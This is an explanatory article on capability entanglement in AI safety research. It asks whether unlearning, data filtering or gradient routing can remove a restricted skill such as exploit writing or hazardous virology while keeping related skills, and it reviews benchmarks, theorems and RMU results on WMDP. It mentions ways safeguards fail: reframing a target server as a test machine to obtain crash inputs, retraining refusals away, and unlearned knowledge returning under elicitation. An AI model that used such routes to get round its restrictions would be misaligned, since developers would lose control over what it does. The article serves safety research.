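# Entangled capabilities: when a restricted AI skill cannot be cleanly separated from related skills

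## What does it mean for two capabilities to be entangled?

In AI safety research, two capabilities of a model are entangled when they depend on so much of the same knowledge that removing one damages the other. This is a problem because developers sometimes want a model to lack a dangerous skill but keep a closely related useful one. Software security is the clearest example, because a model does much of the same work to find flaws in a program whether an engineer wants to repair them or an intruder wants to use them to break in.

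*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a software vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use) into discovery, proof of concept and remediation. A proof of concept is an input that reliably triggers the flaw, and remediation is the patch that fixes it. In the benchmark, an AI agent goes through these stages in order, and the crash report from its own proof of concept feeds into the patching stage. An agent that repairs a flaw this way therefore also does some work that closely resembles attacking.

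| Step | Repairing | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and work out what it does | yes | yes |
| Find the place where it goes wrong | yes | yes |
| Write an input that sets the flaw off | usually, to confirm the flaw and test the fix | yes |
| Find every other place with the same flaw | yes | no |
| Change the code so that the flaw closes and the software still works | yes | no |
| Turn the malfunction into control over the machine | no | yes |

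The steps that only repair requires take substantial work. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file server that builds a file path from whatever the user typed, which lets users read files outside the shared folder. An attacker needs only one such flaw, but a defender has to find them all and can't fix them by turning off downloads, because the server exists to provide them.

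The exploit-only step also requires skills of its own. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) divide exploitation into 16 graded achievements, from reaching the faulty line of code to running the attacker's own program. They argue that crashing a program and taking it over require different skills. They tested eight publicly available models on flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The models nearly always reached the faulty code and could often crash the engine, but only one model took control, and only on one flaw. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), agents received a program before and after a patch, without the source code, and had to identify the flaw that the patch fixed and then exploit it. The strongest agent identified the flaw in 88% of 100 tasks and exploited it in 20%.

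Finding and exploiting flaws can therefore be measured separately, but the size of the gap between them depends on the agent being tested. Lee and Brumley also tested Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, and it exploited 18 of their 41 flaws to run its own code.

Much of the difficulty seems to lie in the steps that attackers and defenders share. EVMbench is a benchmark built on smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the model GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on patching when told which mechanism was broken, and EVMbench's makers attribute most of the difficulty of patching to finding the flaw. If this holds more widely, the help that defenders most need is help that attackers need too. OpenAI's December 2025 post *Strengthening cyber resilience* makes the general point that defensive and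 offensive security work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques".

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge behind vaccine manufacture overlaps with the knowledge behind biological weapons. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) raises the question of which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, somebody planning harm might want it, and both would word the question the same way.

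### Capabilities, and the text that stands in for them

Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capabilities from knowledge. Knowledge is typically a localised piece of information, while capabilities come from many pieces of knowledge working together. A capability is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The restricted capability is the skill that a developer wants a model, or some of its users, not to have. For example, a developer may be happy to give a verified virology laboratory access to a skill that it withholds from the general public. A desired capability is one that the model must keep when the restricted capability is removed.

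Developers use examples to specify what a training algorithm should delete, because it can't act on a description such as "writing exploits". The forget set is data for the restricted domain, and the retain set is data for everything the developer wants to keep. The adjacent set covers the kept domains closest to the restricted one. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, built all three sets from English Wikipedia. The forget set was biology articles, which were about 3.7% of the training text. The adjacent set was articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, and the retain set was the remaining articles, on subjects such as geography, history and culture.

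The adjacent set is treated separately because removing a capability tends to do the most damage to closely related ones. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that removal did more damage to kept examples whose internal representations were closer to the forget set. An average over everything kept can hide this completely. A model might lose much of its medical knowledge but keep its history and geography, and the average would hardly change.

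The sets contain text, but the developer cares about skills, so a forget set is only a proxy for the skill to be removed. A removal can succeed on the text and leave the skill in place. Roland and colleagues used research papers as their cybersecurity data, and a model that predicts such papers badly may still be good at breaking into computers. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes tracing a capability back to particular training data as an open research problem.

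### Loss and the retain–forget trade-off

Most experiments in this field score a model by its next-token loss, also called cross-entropy loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 1.39 if it was one quarter, and zero if it was one. Someone removing biology from a model wants the loss to rise on biology text and stay the same on all other text.

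Raw losses compare badly across domains, because each further reduction in loss costs more computing than the one before. Roland and colleagues therefore convert them into a compute ratio. They take an ordinary model trained on all the data as a baseline, find the point in its training at which it had the same loss as the model under test, and express that point as a fraction of the baseline's full training:

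CR = (baseline compute at which the baseline reached the tested model's loss) ÷ (baseline compute in full)

A compute ratio of 0.6 on virology text means that the tested model predicts that text about as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through its training. Ideally, removal would leave a ratio of at least 1 on everything kept and 0 on the forget set. A ratio of 0 is unrealistic, because a model that is competent in English can predict a fair amount of any virology paper.

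A developer can remove a capability more or less aggressively. Each setting produces two measurements, the increase in loss on the forget set and the increase in loss on the retain set. Across settings, these pairs trace out the retain–forget trade-off. The figures below are invented and describe the same removal on two imaginary networks.

| Rise in loss on the forget set | Rise on the retain set, network A | Rise on the retain set, network B |
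|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Collateral damage is the loss of desired capability that a removal causes. For the same amount of forgetting, network B has four to five times as much of it as network A. On both networks, the last stretch of forgetting causes the most damage. A perfectly clean separation would show zero damage in every row, but real measurements rarely give exact zeros, so calling a separation "clean" always assumes some tolerance. A small average can also hide large damage to part of the retain set. If one twentieth of the retain set took all the damage in the middle row of network A, loss on that twentieth would have risen by 0.6, which is more than the rise on the material that the developer was trying to remove.

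### Hiding a skill and removing it

Developers have several ways to keep a capability away from users, and entanglement affects some more than others. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Output classifiers are separate models that check the main model's output and block what seems harmful. Neither method removes the skill from the model. A user who finds the right wording may still get the model to use it, and anyone with the model's weights can retrain the refusals away and run the model without the classifier.

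The other approaches target the capability inside the network, whereas refusals and classifiers act on the model's outputs. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or skills. Data filtering leaves the relevant material out of the training data. Gradient routing lets labelled data update only chosen parameters during training, which the developer can switch off afterwards.

Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. Training meant to remove a capability doesn't always do so. They cite several studies in which supposedly unlearned knowledge came back, and a little further training is often enough to restore it. Careful experiments therefore include elicitation, in which the tester prompts the model or trains it further to see how much of a seemingly absent capability is still there.

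Suppression largely avoids entanglement inside the network because it leaves both skills in place. But a filter can't use the text alone to distinguish a vaccine researcher's question from the identical question asked by somebody planning harm, so Wybitul proposes checking who is asking. The claim about entangled capabilities applies to removal, which has to separate the skills themselves.

### The claim, and three ways to read it

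Roland and colleagues report considerable success at separating domains with a form of gradient routing, but the first limitation they list is that where the capabilities a developer wants to restrict "overlap substantially with desired ones, clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". They ran no experiment to test this. The domains they made removable were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and no two of these are related in the way that exploiting a flaw is related to repairing it. The sentence also doesn't specify how much overlap is substantial or how complete a separation must be to count as clean.

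People who say that two capabilities cannot be separated may mean any of three things, and the differences are large enough to deserve names.

- **The method reading:** the methods that developers have today fail to separate the two.
- **The network reading:** a given trained network cannot be cut so that one capability goes and the other stays, whatever method somebody uses on it.
- **The task reading:** no method can separate the two in any network, however it was trained, because anything that can do the desired task can already do the restricted one or is a trivial step away from it.

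Each reading is stronger than the one above it. The words "regardless of method" fit the task reading best, and "may be" keeps it a conjecture. Others have made related claims of different strengths. Siddiqui and colleagues describe an objection, which they call the "Futility of Removal", that knowledge in large models is so diffuse and interconnected that nobody can practically cut out the hazardous part without harming general reasoning. This is the network reading applied to large models in general. They answer that even imperfect removal makes an attack harder for someone with limited resources, which defends removal as useful but mostly concedes that it can't be done cleanly. Wybitul raises the possibility that some harmful knowledge breaks down into parts that are all indispensable for harmless work, which comes close to the task reading, but only for those cases.

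Evidence that two capabilities are entangled in one sense tends to get treated as evidence that they are entangled in a stronger sense, which is a mistake. For example, one method's failure to separate two capabilities doesn't show that every method would fail. Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to the same networks. One of them, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, steers the network's internal activity on forget text towards random directions. Another, Weight Divergence Regularization, drives the network's weights away from their starting values while training it on the retain set, and it raised retain loss about a hundred times as much as Representation Misdirection did. An experimenter who had tried only Weight Divergence Regularization would have thought the capabilities in those networks were hard to separate. But a small rise in retain loss may just mean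 that the removal was shallow, and only elicitation can show whether the knowledge is still there. Barez and colleagues report a finding that much of the effect of representation misdirection comes from injected noise and not from removed knowledge.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) gives an even clearer example of a method failing where separation was possible. It defines collateral forgetting as damage to kept examples that retraining without the forget set would have avoided. In simple regression models, one common kind of unlearning provably concentrates this avoidable damage on the kept examples most closely aligned with the forgotten one.

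Entanglement in one network does not show that the tasks themselves are entangled, because it can depend on how the network was trained. Wybitul and colleagues trained six networks on the same Wikipedia text and varied only the training procedure, so that some networks mixed biology with other subjects more than others did. They then compared the networks at the same level of forgetting. Under two of the unlearning methods, the most mixed network lost about four times as much performance on the retain set as the least mixed networks. Under the third method it lost about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. The articles were identical, so the differences cannot come from what biology has in common with the rest of Wikipedia. The researchers acknowledge that their training procedure may have altered other properties of the networks besides the mixing, but those properties would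 also belong to the network and not to the subject matter.

Failed removals, however many, therefore cannot establish the task reading, which requires an argument about the tasks themselves. A single clean separation that survives elicitation would refute the task reading for that pair of capabilities but leave the question open for every other pair.

### Overlap in the tasks and entanglement in the network

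The three readings rest on a distinction between two things that "entangled" can mean. Capability overlap is the knowledge and skill that two tasks both require, whatever network performs them. A human engineer and a human intruder both have to understand the code, however their brains are organized. Representational entanglement is the degree to which a particular network uses the same internal structure for two domains. It can differ between two networks trained on the same text, as it did in the Wikipedia experiment.

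Either kind of entanglement can occur without much of the other. A network might store flaw-finding twice, once among its repair skills and once among its exploit skills. Its representational entanglement would be low, and a developer could delete the exploit copy with almost no collateral damage. The measurements would look good, but an attacker could still use the repair copy to find flaws. Conversely, a small network with limited capacity might use some of the same parameters for virology and church architecture, so that removing the virology damages the architecture even though the tasks have almost nothing in common. A different training procedure might fix this second problem, but none can fix the first, where the developer has to decide how much of the shared skill to give up or whom to trust with it.

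In the table of steps at the beginning, attacker and defender both need to read code and find the flaw. This is capability overlap, and any method that removes these skills from the attacker also removes them from the defender. The table lists turning a malfunction into control over the machine only for the attacker. If removing that skill still harmed repair, the cause would be either the particular network or a table that is too coarse. The table may well be too coarse, since an engineer who cannot tell which crashes an intruder could exploit will have trouble deciding which to fix first. Barez and colleagues also warn that a model stripped of detailed knowledge about vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid similar ones in new settings.

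## Why might no training method be able to separate two capabilities?

Three arguments might show that the tasks themselves make two capabilities inseparable. The derivation argument starts from the observation that some facts follow from others. The reduction argument starts from how little it may take to turn one skill into another. The statistical argument uses theorems about hiding one attribute of the data while predicting another. Nobody appears to have published a formal proof that a language model can't lose one capability while keeping a related one. The closest theorems concern image generators, fairness and data deletion, so the case for language models relies on informal reasoning and analogy.

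### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose facts A and B together imply C, and a developer wants a model to lose only C. For example, A could be that a function in an imaginary program copies a user's input into memory without checking its length, and B that overlong input overwrites whatever sits next to it in memory. C would then be that a long enough input to this function will overwrite adjacent memory. An engineer who repairs programs needs facts like A and B all the time. A model that knows both and can reason may work out C when asked, even if no trace of C is left in its weights.

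Critics of unlearning conclude that the developer has three bad options: also remove A or B, remove the model's ability to draw inferences, or block only this inference.

Removing A or B removes more knowledge than the developer wanted to give up. How much more depends on what else the removed fact is useful for, which the argument leaves open. The developer can remove whichever of the two the desired tasks need less, and some premises are useful for very little besides C. But C may follow from several sets of premises. If it follows from A and B, from A and D, and from E and F, then a model without A can still derive C from E and F, so the developer must also remove one of those. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that capabilities could return in this way. A model that has lost its knowledge of one chemical synthesis might find another pathway to a harmful substance, and a model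 that has lost its knowledge of exploits might rebuild them from basic programming concepts.

Connections between facts affect how hard they are to remove, but the best-connected facts aren't always the hardest. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) compared how connected a fact was to the rest of a model's knowledge with whether it came back after unlearning. The two were consistently related, but the direction of the relationship depended on the unlearning algorithm. Even the critics accept that developers can remove isolated facts, such as one person's private data, and clusters of facts with few links to anything else.

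The critics are right that removing the ability to infer would get rid of C along with most of what makes the model useful, though it's hard to imagine a developer trying this.

The remaining option is to block the single inference. Critics object that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and "reason normally, except about this" isn't a simple function. They therefore expect training to produce either a block so shallow that a rewording or a little further training gets past it, or one so broad that it damages reasoning elsewhere. This is a plausible prediction about current training methods, but it doesn't show that such a block is impossible. A function that answers every question normally except those about C certainly exists, and a large enough network can represent it, so the objection supports only the method reading.

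A better objection is that the block may not matter, because a user who can get A and B from the model can combine them without its help. The block makes a difference when that last step is hard for a person, but not when it is easy.

Whether a model that re-derives C has failed to forget it also depends on what "unlearning" means. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues for reserving the word for changes that leave a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. A model trained on A and B but never on C might well derive C, and by this standard an unlearned model should then do so too. The paper also points out that an order to forget a fact is ambiguous. A developer who wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France still has to decide whether it may say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital.

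*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) sets a different goal, closer to what safety requires. For any query, the probability that the model reveals the target knowledge must stay below a small tolerance, and the model's overall capability must stay about the same. "Any query" includes queries that lead the model to derive C from A and B, so the derivation argument is a problem for this goal.

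Even if a model can rebuild a missing skill from related ones, restricting the skill still gives some protection when rebuilding it is slow or unreliable. If rebuilding takes ten steps in a row, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the chain in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of attempts. An attacker who can check results quickly can keep trying, and twenty attempts produce at least one success about 90% of the time. Exploits are fairly easy to check by running them. In biology a single check may take weeks in a laboratory, so the same error rate gives much more protection. The protection also weakens as models improve. At 99% accuracy per step, the chain succeeds about nine times in ten. Models can sometimes infer facts that developers withheld from them, and only experiments can show how reliably they do it.

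### The distance from one task to the other

The reduction argument replaces the question of what implies what with a quantity. Let e be the least extra data, computing or instruction that turns a model good at the desired task into one good at the restricted task. No method that preserves the desired task can make the restricted one harder to reach than e. The derivation is short:

1. Write cost(M) for the least extra effort that brings a model M up to standard on the restricted task. Let e be the largest value of cost(M) among all models that are up to standard on the desired task.
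2. If a removal method preserves the desired task, the model M′ that it produces is one of those models.
3. Therefore cost(M′) ≤ e.

Nothing in these lines depends on the method, so the conclusion covers unlearning, data filtering, gradient routing and anything that somebody invents later.

Suppose the desired task is to confirm reported flaws by writing inputs that crash a program, and the restricted task is to crash a stranger's server that runs the same program. Suppose also that a model can confirm 80 out of 100 flaws for an engineer. An attacker can get the same 80 crashing inputs by describing the server as a test machine, which takes about 20 words, so e is small, at about 20 words. If the developer changes the model until the attacker gets only 30 inputs, the engineer also gets only 30, because both are asking for the same thing.

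As an example of a large e, suppose the desired task is finding and patching flaws, and the restricted task is turning a browser crash into control over the machine. Suppose also that an ordinary model needs only a prompt to do the restricted task, while the most resistant model anyone could build that is still good at repairs would need 10,000 worked examples and 5,000 hours of training on one processor. Removal can then force an attacker to do up to 5,000 hours of training instead of writing a prompt. At an assumed two dollars an hour, that training would cost $10,000, which would deter many hobbyists but no governments. If a model regains the skill after 100 hours of retraining, the unlearning method used on it has achieved a fiftieth of the possible resistance, measured in training time.

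The weak point is the phrase "all models", because the task reading requires a recipe that works with little effort on every competent model. In the server example, the attacker's recipe uses only the model's answers on the desired task, so it works on any model that gives those answers, regardless of its internals. Computer scientists call this a reduction, meaning that a solution to one problem can be converted into a solution to another with little extra work. A recipe that involves further training is different, because the amount of training required depends on the network. One repair model might learn to write exploits in 100 hours, while another that is equally good at repairs might need 5,000.

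*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question whether any technique can make a model hard to fine-tune for harmful uses but easy to fine-tune for benign ones. Barez and colleagues report that the attempts so far substantially reduce efficiency, stability and performance on benign tasks. An attacker with enough data and computing power can also train another model from scratch, so e can never exceed the cost of doing that.

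Many restricted tasks need content that the desired task doesn't supply, which raises e. For most of the public models that Lee and Brumley tested, a prompt evidently wasn't enough to get from reaching a browser flaw to taking control, though a short course of training might have been.

The value of e also depends on how well the developer requires a model to perform the desired task. If a repair model has to fix only 60 flaws in 100 instead of 80, more models qualify. Since e is the largest cost among the qualifying models, it can only rise or stay the same. So e is a curve with a value for each level of desired performance, much like the retain–forget trade-off. Developers can try to estimate points on this curve with small training runs. *CyberDualEval* (2026) applies a similar idea to single answers, scoring each by how much it would reduce the effort a user still needs to carry out actual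 misuse.

### Hiding an attribute that the answer depends on

Fairness research has an impossibility theorem for a broadly similar problem. A bank might want a lending model whose internal representation of an applicant carries no information about gender, so that no decision based on it can depend on gender. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that removing this information reduces accuracy whenever the correct answer is "yes" more often in one group than in the other.

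An invented example from security helps explain the theorem. A model reads bug reports and decides which bugs need fixing today. Some bugs are exploitable and others are harmless crashes, and the developer wants the model's representation to hide which are which. Suppose 70% of the exploitable bugs actually need fixing today, compared with 20% of the harmless ones. These percentages are the base rates.

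If the representation hides exploitability completely, the model must answer "fix today" equally often for both kinds of bug. Call that share q. Among exploitable bugs the true share is 0.7, so the model is wrong about at least |0.7 − q| of them. Among the rest it is wrong about at least |q − 0.2|. Together:

|0.7 − q| + |q − 0.2| ≥ 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5

The two error rates add up to at least 50%, whatever the network or the training method, so at least one group has an error rate of 25% or more.

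| Share of "fix today" answers (q) | Least error, exploitable bugs | Least error, other bugs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The overall error rate can be much lower than this. If only 5% of bugs are exploitable, a model with q at 0.20 could have an overall error of 2.5% while misjudging half the exploitable ones. The bound is looser if the hiding can be imperfect. If the model's "fix today" rates for the two kinds of bug may differ by up to d, the errors must add up to at least 0.5 − d.

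Zhao and Gordon tested the theorem on records from the 1994 US census. One network predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. A second network predicted the person's gender from the first one's internal features, and training penalised the first network when the second was correct.

| Strength of the penalty | Gap between the groups' prediction rates | Sum of the two error rates | Least sum the theorem allows |
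|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

Most of the hiding, which narrowed the gap from 0.189 to 0.032, added only 0.020 to the errors. The much stronger penalty then added another 0.065 for almost no further hiding. The theorem's minimum barely changed between the last two rows, so the theorem doesn't explain that final increase, and a better method might have avoided it.

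The general form of the result also applies to capability removal. The data determine a minimum amount of damage that no method can avoid, which is the kind of result the task reading requires. If the right answer to a desired question depends on restricted information, a model with no trace of that information will sometimes get the answer wrong.

The numbers don't apply to removing a skill, because hiding an attribute is a much stronger requirement. A developer who wants to stop a model from writing exploits doesn't need to stop it from recognising exploitable bugs, and a model might recognise all of them without being able to exploit any. The theorem also measures information, but not the work it takes to use it. A program's source code contains all the information needed to deduce many of its flaws, but finding them takes skill, which is what a developer who restricts a capability is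 trying to remove. Finally, the theorem applies to yes-or-no predictions from a fixed representation, when nobody retrains the network afterwards.

Weaker requirements can be met without losing accuracy. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that requiring only equal error rates in the two groups still allows a perfect predictor, even when the base rates differ.

Later work on concept erasure asks how much of *everything* in a representation can survive when one concept has to go. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) answers in terms of information. Let X be the original representation, A the concept, and Z the representation after erasure. Erasure is perfect if Z gives no information about A, and in that case

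I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information that Z keeps about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

Suppose that X has four equally likely values, two for exploitable bugs and two for harmless ones. Identifying the value takes two bits, one of which separates exploitable from harmless, so at most one bit can remain once that distinction is removed. Merging the first exploitable value with the first harmless one, and the second with the second, removes the distinction and keeps the whole remaining bit. This works because the probabilities within the two groups match. If exploitable bugs took their two values with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 while the harmless ones stayed even, the limit would drop to 0.73 bits, and according to the paper, no map would reach it. A map that gives both groups an even split would keep about 0.55 bits.

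Under the paper's assumptions, which include a finite set of possible representations, a concept can always be erased perfectly, but the amount of other information lost varies. In the paper's experiments, existing linear methods kept much of the information but left the concept recoverable. More aggressive non-linear methods hid the concept but squeezed the representations into a small region, which lost most of the information they held. The limit on how much information can survive perfect erasure applies to everything in the representation, and a desired capability may need far less than that.

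### The nearest theorems about removal

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, come closest to an impossibility theorem about removal, but for models that generate images. They represent a concept such as "horse" as a region of activations, the internal values that a network computes when a prompt leads it to draw a horse. The entanglement coefficient κ is the fraction of the horse region that other concepts also occupy. After an attempt to erase horses, ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces one, and γ is how far the activations for other concepts have moved on average. A constant L limits how fast the probability of a horse can change as activations move. The theorem is:

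γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

In the proof sketch, an edit that stops the network from drawing horses must move the horse activations by at least (1 − ε)/L. Donkeys, foals and other neighbouring concepts share a fraction κ of the region those activations occupy, so their activations move too. If κ is above zero, no edit can erase horses perfectly without moving other activations.

Wang and colleagues then tried 13 erasure methods on the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. Averaged over five target concepts, no method both suppressed the target in more than 90% of direct requests and kept more than 80% of the neighbouring concepts intact. STEREO, one of the most aggressive methods, suppressed the target in 99.8% of requests but kept only 18% of its neighbours. It kept 32% of the neighbours of "castle" (estimated κ = 0.27) and 2% of the neighbours of "dog" (estimated κ = 0.89). The trend was weaker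 for five further targets, where the average share of neighbours kept across four methods fell only from 65% to 59% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

All this is evidence that the overlap depends on the particular network. The estimated κ of "castle" was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in a related generator, SDXL, although a castle is the same thing in both. Wang and colleagues warn that the absolute values depend on where in the network κ is measured, and they rely only on the ranking. They tested everyday objects, not harmful content. The theorem applies to a network that has already been trained, so it doesn't limit what a developer could achieve by training a different one with less overlap.

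*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) gives a conditional proof for multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text. If a developer added some knowledge by fine-tuning, subtracting the same change from the weights removes it without harming anything the model could do before. Knowledge from the original training cannot be removed this way. Under the paper's assumptions, every successful removal of that knowledge among the models it considers reduces retained performance to some extent. But those assumptions already link movement away from the original weights to a loss of retained performance, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether they hold in practice.

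Two other papers with "impossibility" in their titles prove different results. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) is about matching a model retrained without the forget set. It proves that, for linear models, gradient ascent (training in reverse on the forget set) never narrows the gap between two models that saw the same data in a different order. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filters on prompts and outputs face severe computational barriers.

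In Zhao and Gordon's theorem and in Wang and colleagues', the minimum damage starts at zero and grows with the overlap, so a slight overlap may require almost no damage. *Geometric-disentangement Unlearning* (2025) applies this idea. Each unlearning step moves the network's weights in some direction, and the method removes the part of that movement that disturbs the loss on retained data. If the step lies at 60 degrees to the directions that matter for the retained data, 87% of its length remains. At 10 degrees only 17% remains, and at zero nothing does. The guarantee covers individual updates and the retained examples, so a skill that those examples represent badly can still suffer. The angle also depends on the network, and a developer may have some influence over it, since the training procedure changed how entangled Wybitul and colleagues' networks were.

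## What is damaged when a capability is removed from a finished model?

Theorems can set a minimum for the damage, but only experiments show how much damage today's methods do. Most of these experiments use unlearning, because changing a finished model costs far less than training a new one. Several later studies use Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) for comparison. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU to remove knowledge that could help somebody make biological weapons or attack computers.

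### How RMU works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU scrambles the activations on hazardous text and tries to leave them alone on everything else:

1. Make two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and training changes the other.
2. Pick a random direction u, keep it fixed, and multiply it by a constant c. The result, c·u, is the target for hazardous text.
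3. Run the changing copy on forget text. At one chosen layer, measure the squared distance between its activations and c·u. The average over all tokens is the forget loss.
4. Run both copies on retain text and measure the squared distance between their activations at the same layer. The average is the retain loss.
5. Adjust the weights of that layer and the two before it so that the combined loss falls, and repeat.

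If M′ is the changing copy, M the frozen one and t a token, the combined loss is:

L = average of ‖M′(t) − c·u‖² on forget text + α × average of ‖M′(t) − M(t)‖² on retain text

The constant α sets the weight given to damage on the retain text. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that enlarging the activations in earlier layers makes them hard for later layers to process, so the model can no longer give a sensible answer.

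Suppose a layer has only two activations per token. A token from a virology paper has activations (3, 1), and the target is (6, 8), so the forget loss is 3² + 7² = 58. The retain loss starts at zero because the copies are still identical. Now suppose an update moves the virology token to (6, 7) but also moves a token of ordinary text from (2, 5) to (2, 4). Both losses are now 1. If α is 10, the combined loss falls from 58 to 11, so the update is an improvement. If α is 100, the combined loss rises to 101, and training requires an update that disturbs ordinary text less.

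A sentence from an introductory virology course might appear in neither set. The formula then has no term that keeps the model's activations on that sentence unchanged, so they will probably move too if they resemble its activations on the research papers.

### A good average and damaged neighbours

Li and colleagues tested RMU on their own benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,520 are on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The forget sets were biology research papers and passages from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general capabilities.

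Two tests measured the abilities that remained after the removal. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, and MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10. SCRUB, SSD and LLMU are earlier unlearning methods.

| Model | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cyber (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1 | 7.33 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| after LLMU | 44.7 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 39.5 |
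| after SCRUB | 51.2 | 1.43 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| after SSD | 40.7 | 5.48 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
| after RMU | 57.1 | 7.10 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Yi-34B | 72.6 | 7.65 | 75.3 | 49.7 |
| after RMU | 70.6 | 7.59 | 30.7 | 29.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2 | 8.30 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| after RMU | 67.1 | 8.17 | 34.0 | 30.8 |

RMU lowered scores on hazardous-knowledge questions almost to the level of guessing, while lowering MMLU scores by only one or two points. The older methods removed less hazardous knowledge and lowered MMLU scores by between 7 and 17 points. At the time, the RMU results looked like a nearly clean separation, though all three models are weak by 2026 standards.

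The results for individual subjects were less encouraging. Accuracy stayed about the same on college biology and college computer science but dropped greatly on virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the removed material. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU "unlearns too much", because it also removed introductory knowledge.

This doesn't show in the average because MMLU covers 57 subjects. If each subject counts equally, Zephyr's one-point fall could mean that every subject lost one point, or that virology and computer security lost 28.5 points each while the other 55 lost nothing. A 28.5-point loss would take a model from the mid-fifties down to the level of guessing.

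Li and colleagues blame the retain set, which contained only general Wikipedia text and so gave RMU no way to separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology. They had collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computing text, but RMU worked better with retain text unlike the forget text, because similar text made the model relearn what it was supposed to lose. Ordinary and hazardous biology may overlap so much that teaching one teaches the other. RMU's scrambling may also be so shallow that almost any biology text undoes it.

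Some of the computer security knowledge that was lost may have been what the unlearning was meant to remove. Nearly half of the WMDP cybersecurity questions (1,090 of 2,225) are categorized as assembly review, function review or packet dissection. Assembly is code in a form close to what the processor runs, and packets are the units in which data travels over a network. Attackers and defenders both need to be able to read assembly and packets. A model that does no better than guessing on these questions has therefore lost some of the skill needed to fix security flaws, however precise the unlearning method was. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing this kind of knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers, and suggest that developers give approved users the unrestricted model.

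Later methods improve on RMU's scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP accuracy than RMU on two small models, one of them Zephyr-7B, with slightly higher accuracy on MMLU. But its MMLU figure is also an average across subjects, so it can rise even if accuracy on virology falls.

### Harmless questions with a forbidden word in them

RMU can also damage a model's performance on subjects unrelated to the removed material. According to *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), a single word from the forget set in a harmless question is enough to make a model treated with RMU or a related method misbehave. The paper compares these words to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a model, and proposes adding random noise as a remedy.

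Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *BLUR* by replacing one wrong answer in MMLU questions with a term common in the forget set. In one abstract algebra question, the wrong answer "2" became "Mpro", the name of a coronavirus enzyme. The right answer stayed the same, and the new option should have been easy to reject, but the RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. The accuracy of models treated with gradient ascent (training in reverse on the forget set) and three other methods changed by less than two percentage points, and in some cases rose.

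Algebra and virology have little in common, so capability overlap can't explain an 11-point loss on questions like this one. RMU seems to have trained the model to fail when certain words appear. A benchmark that keeps its forget and retain questions well apart would not detect this.

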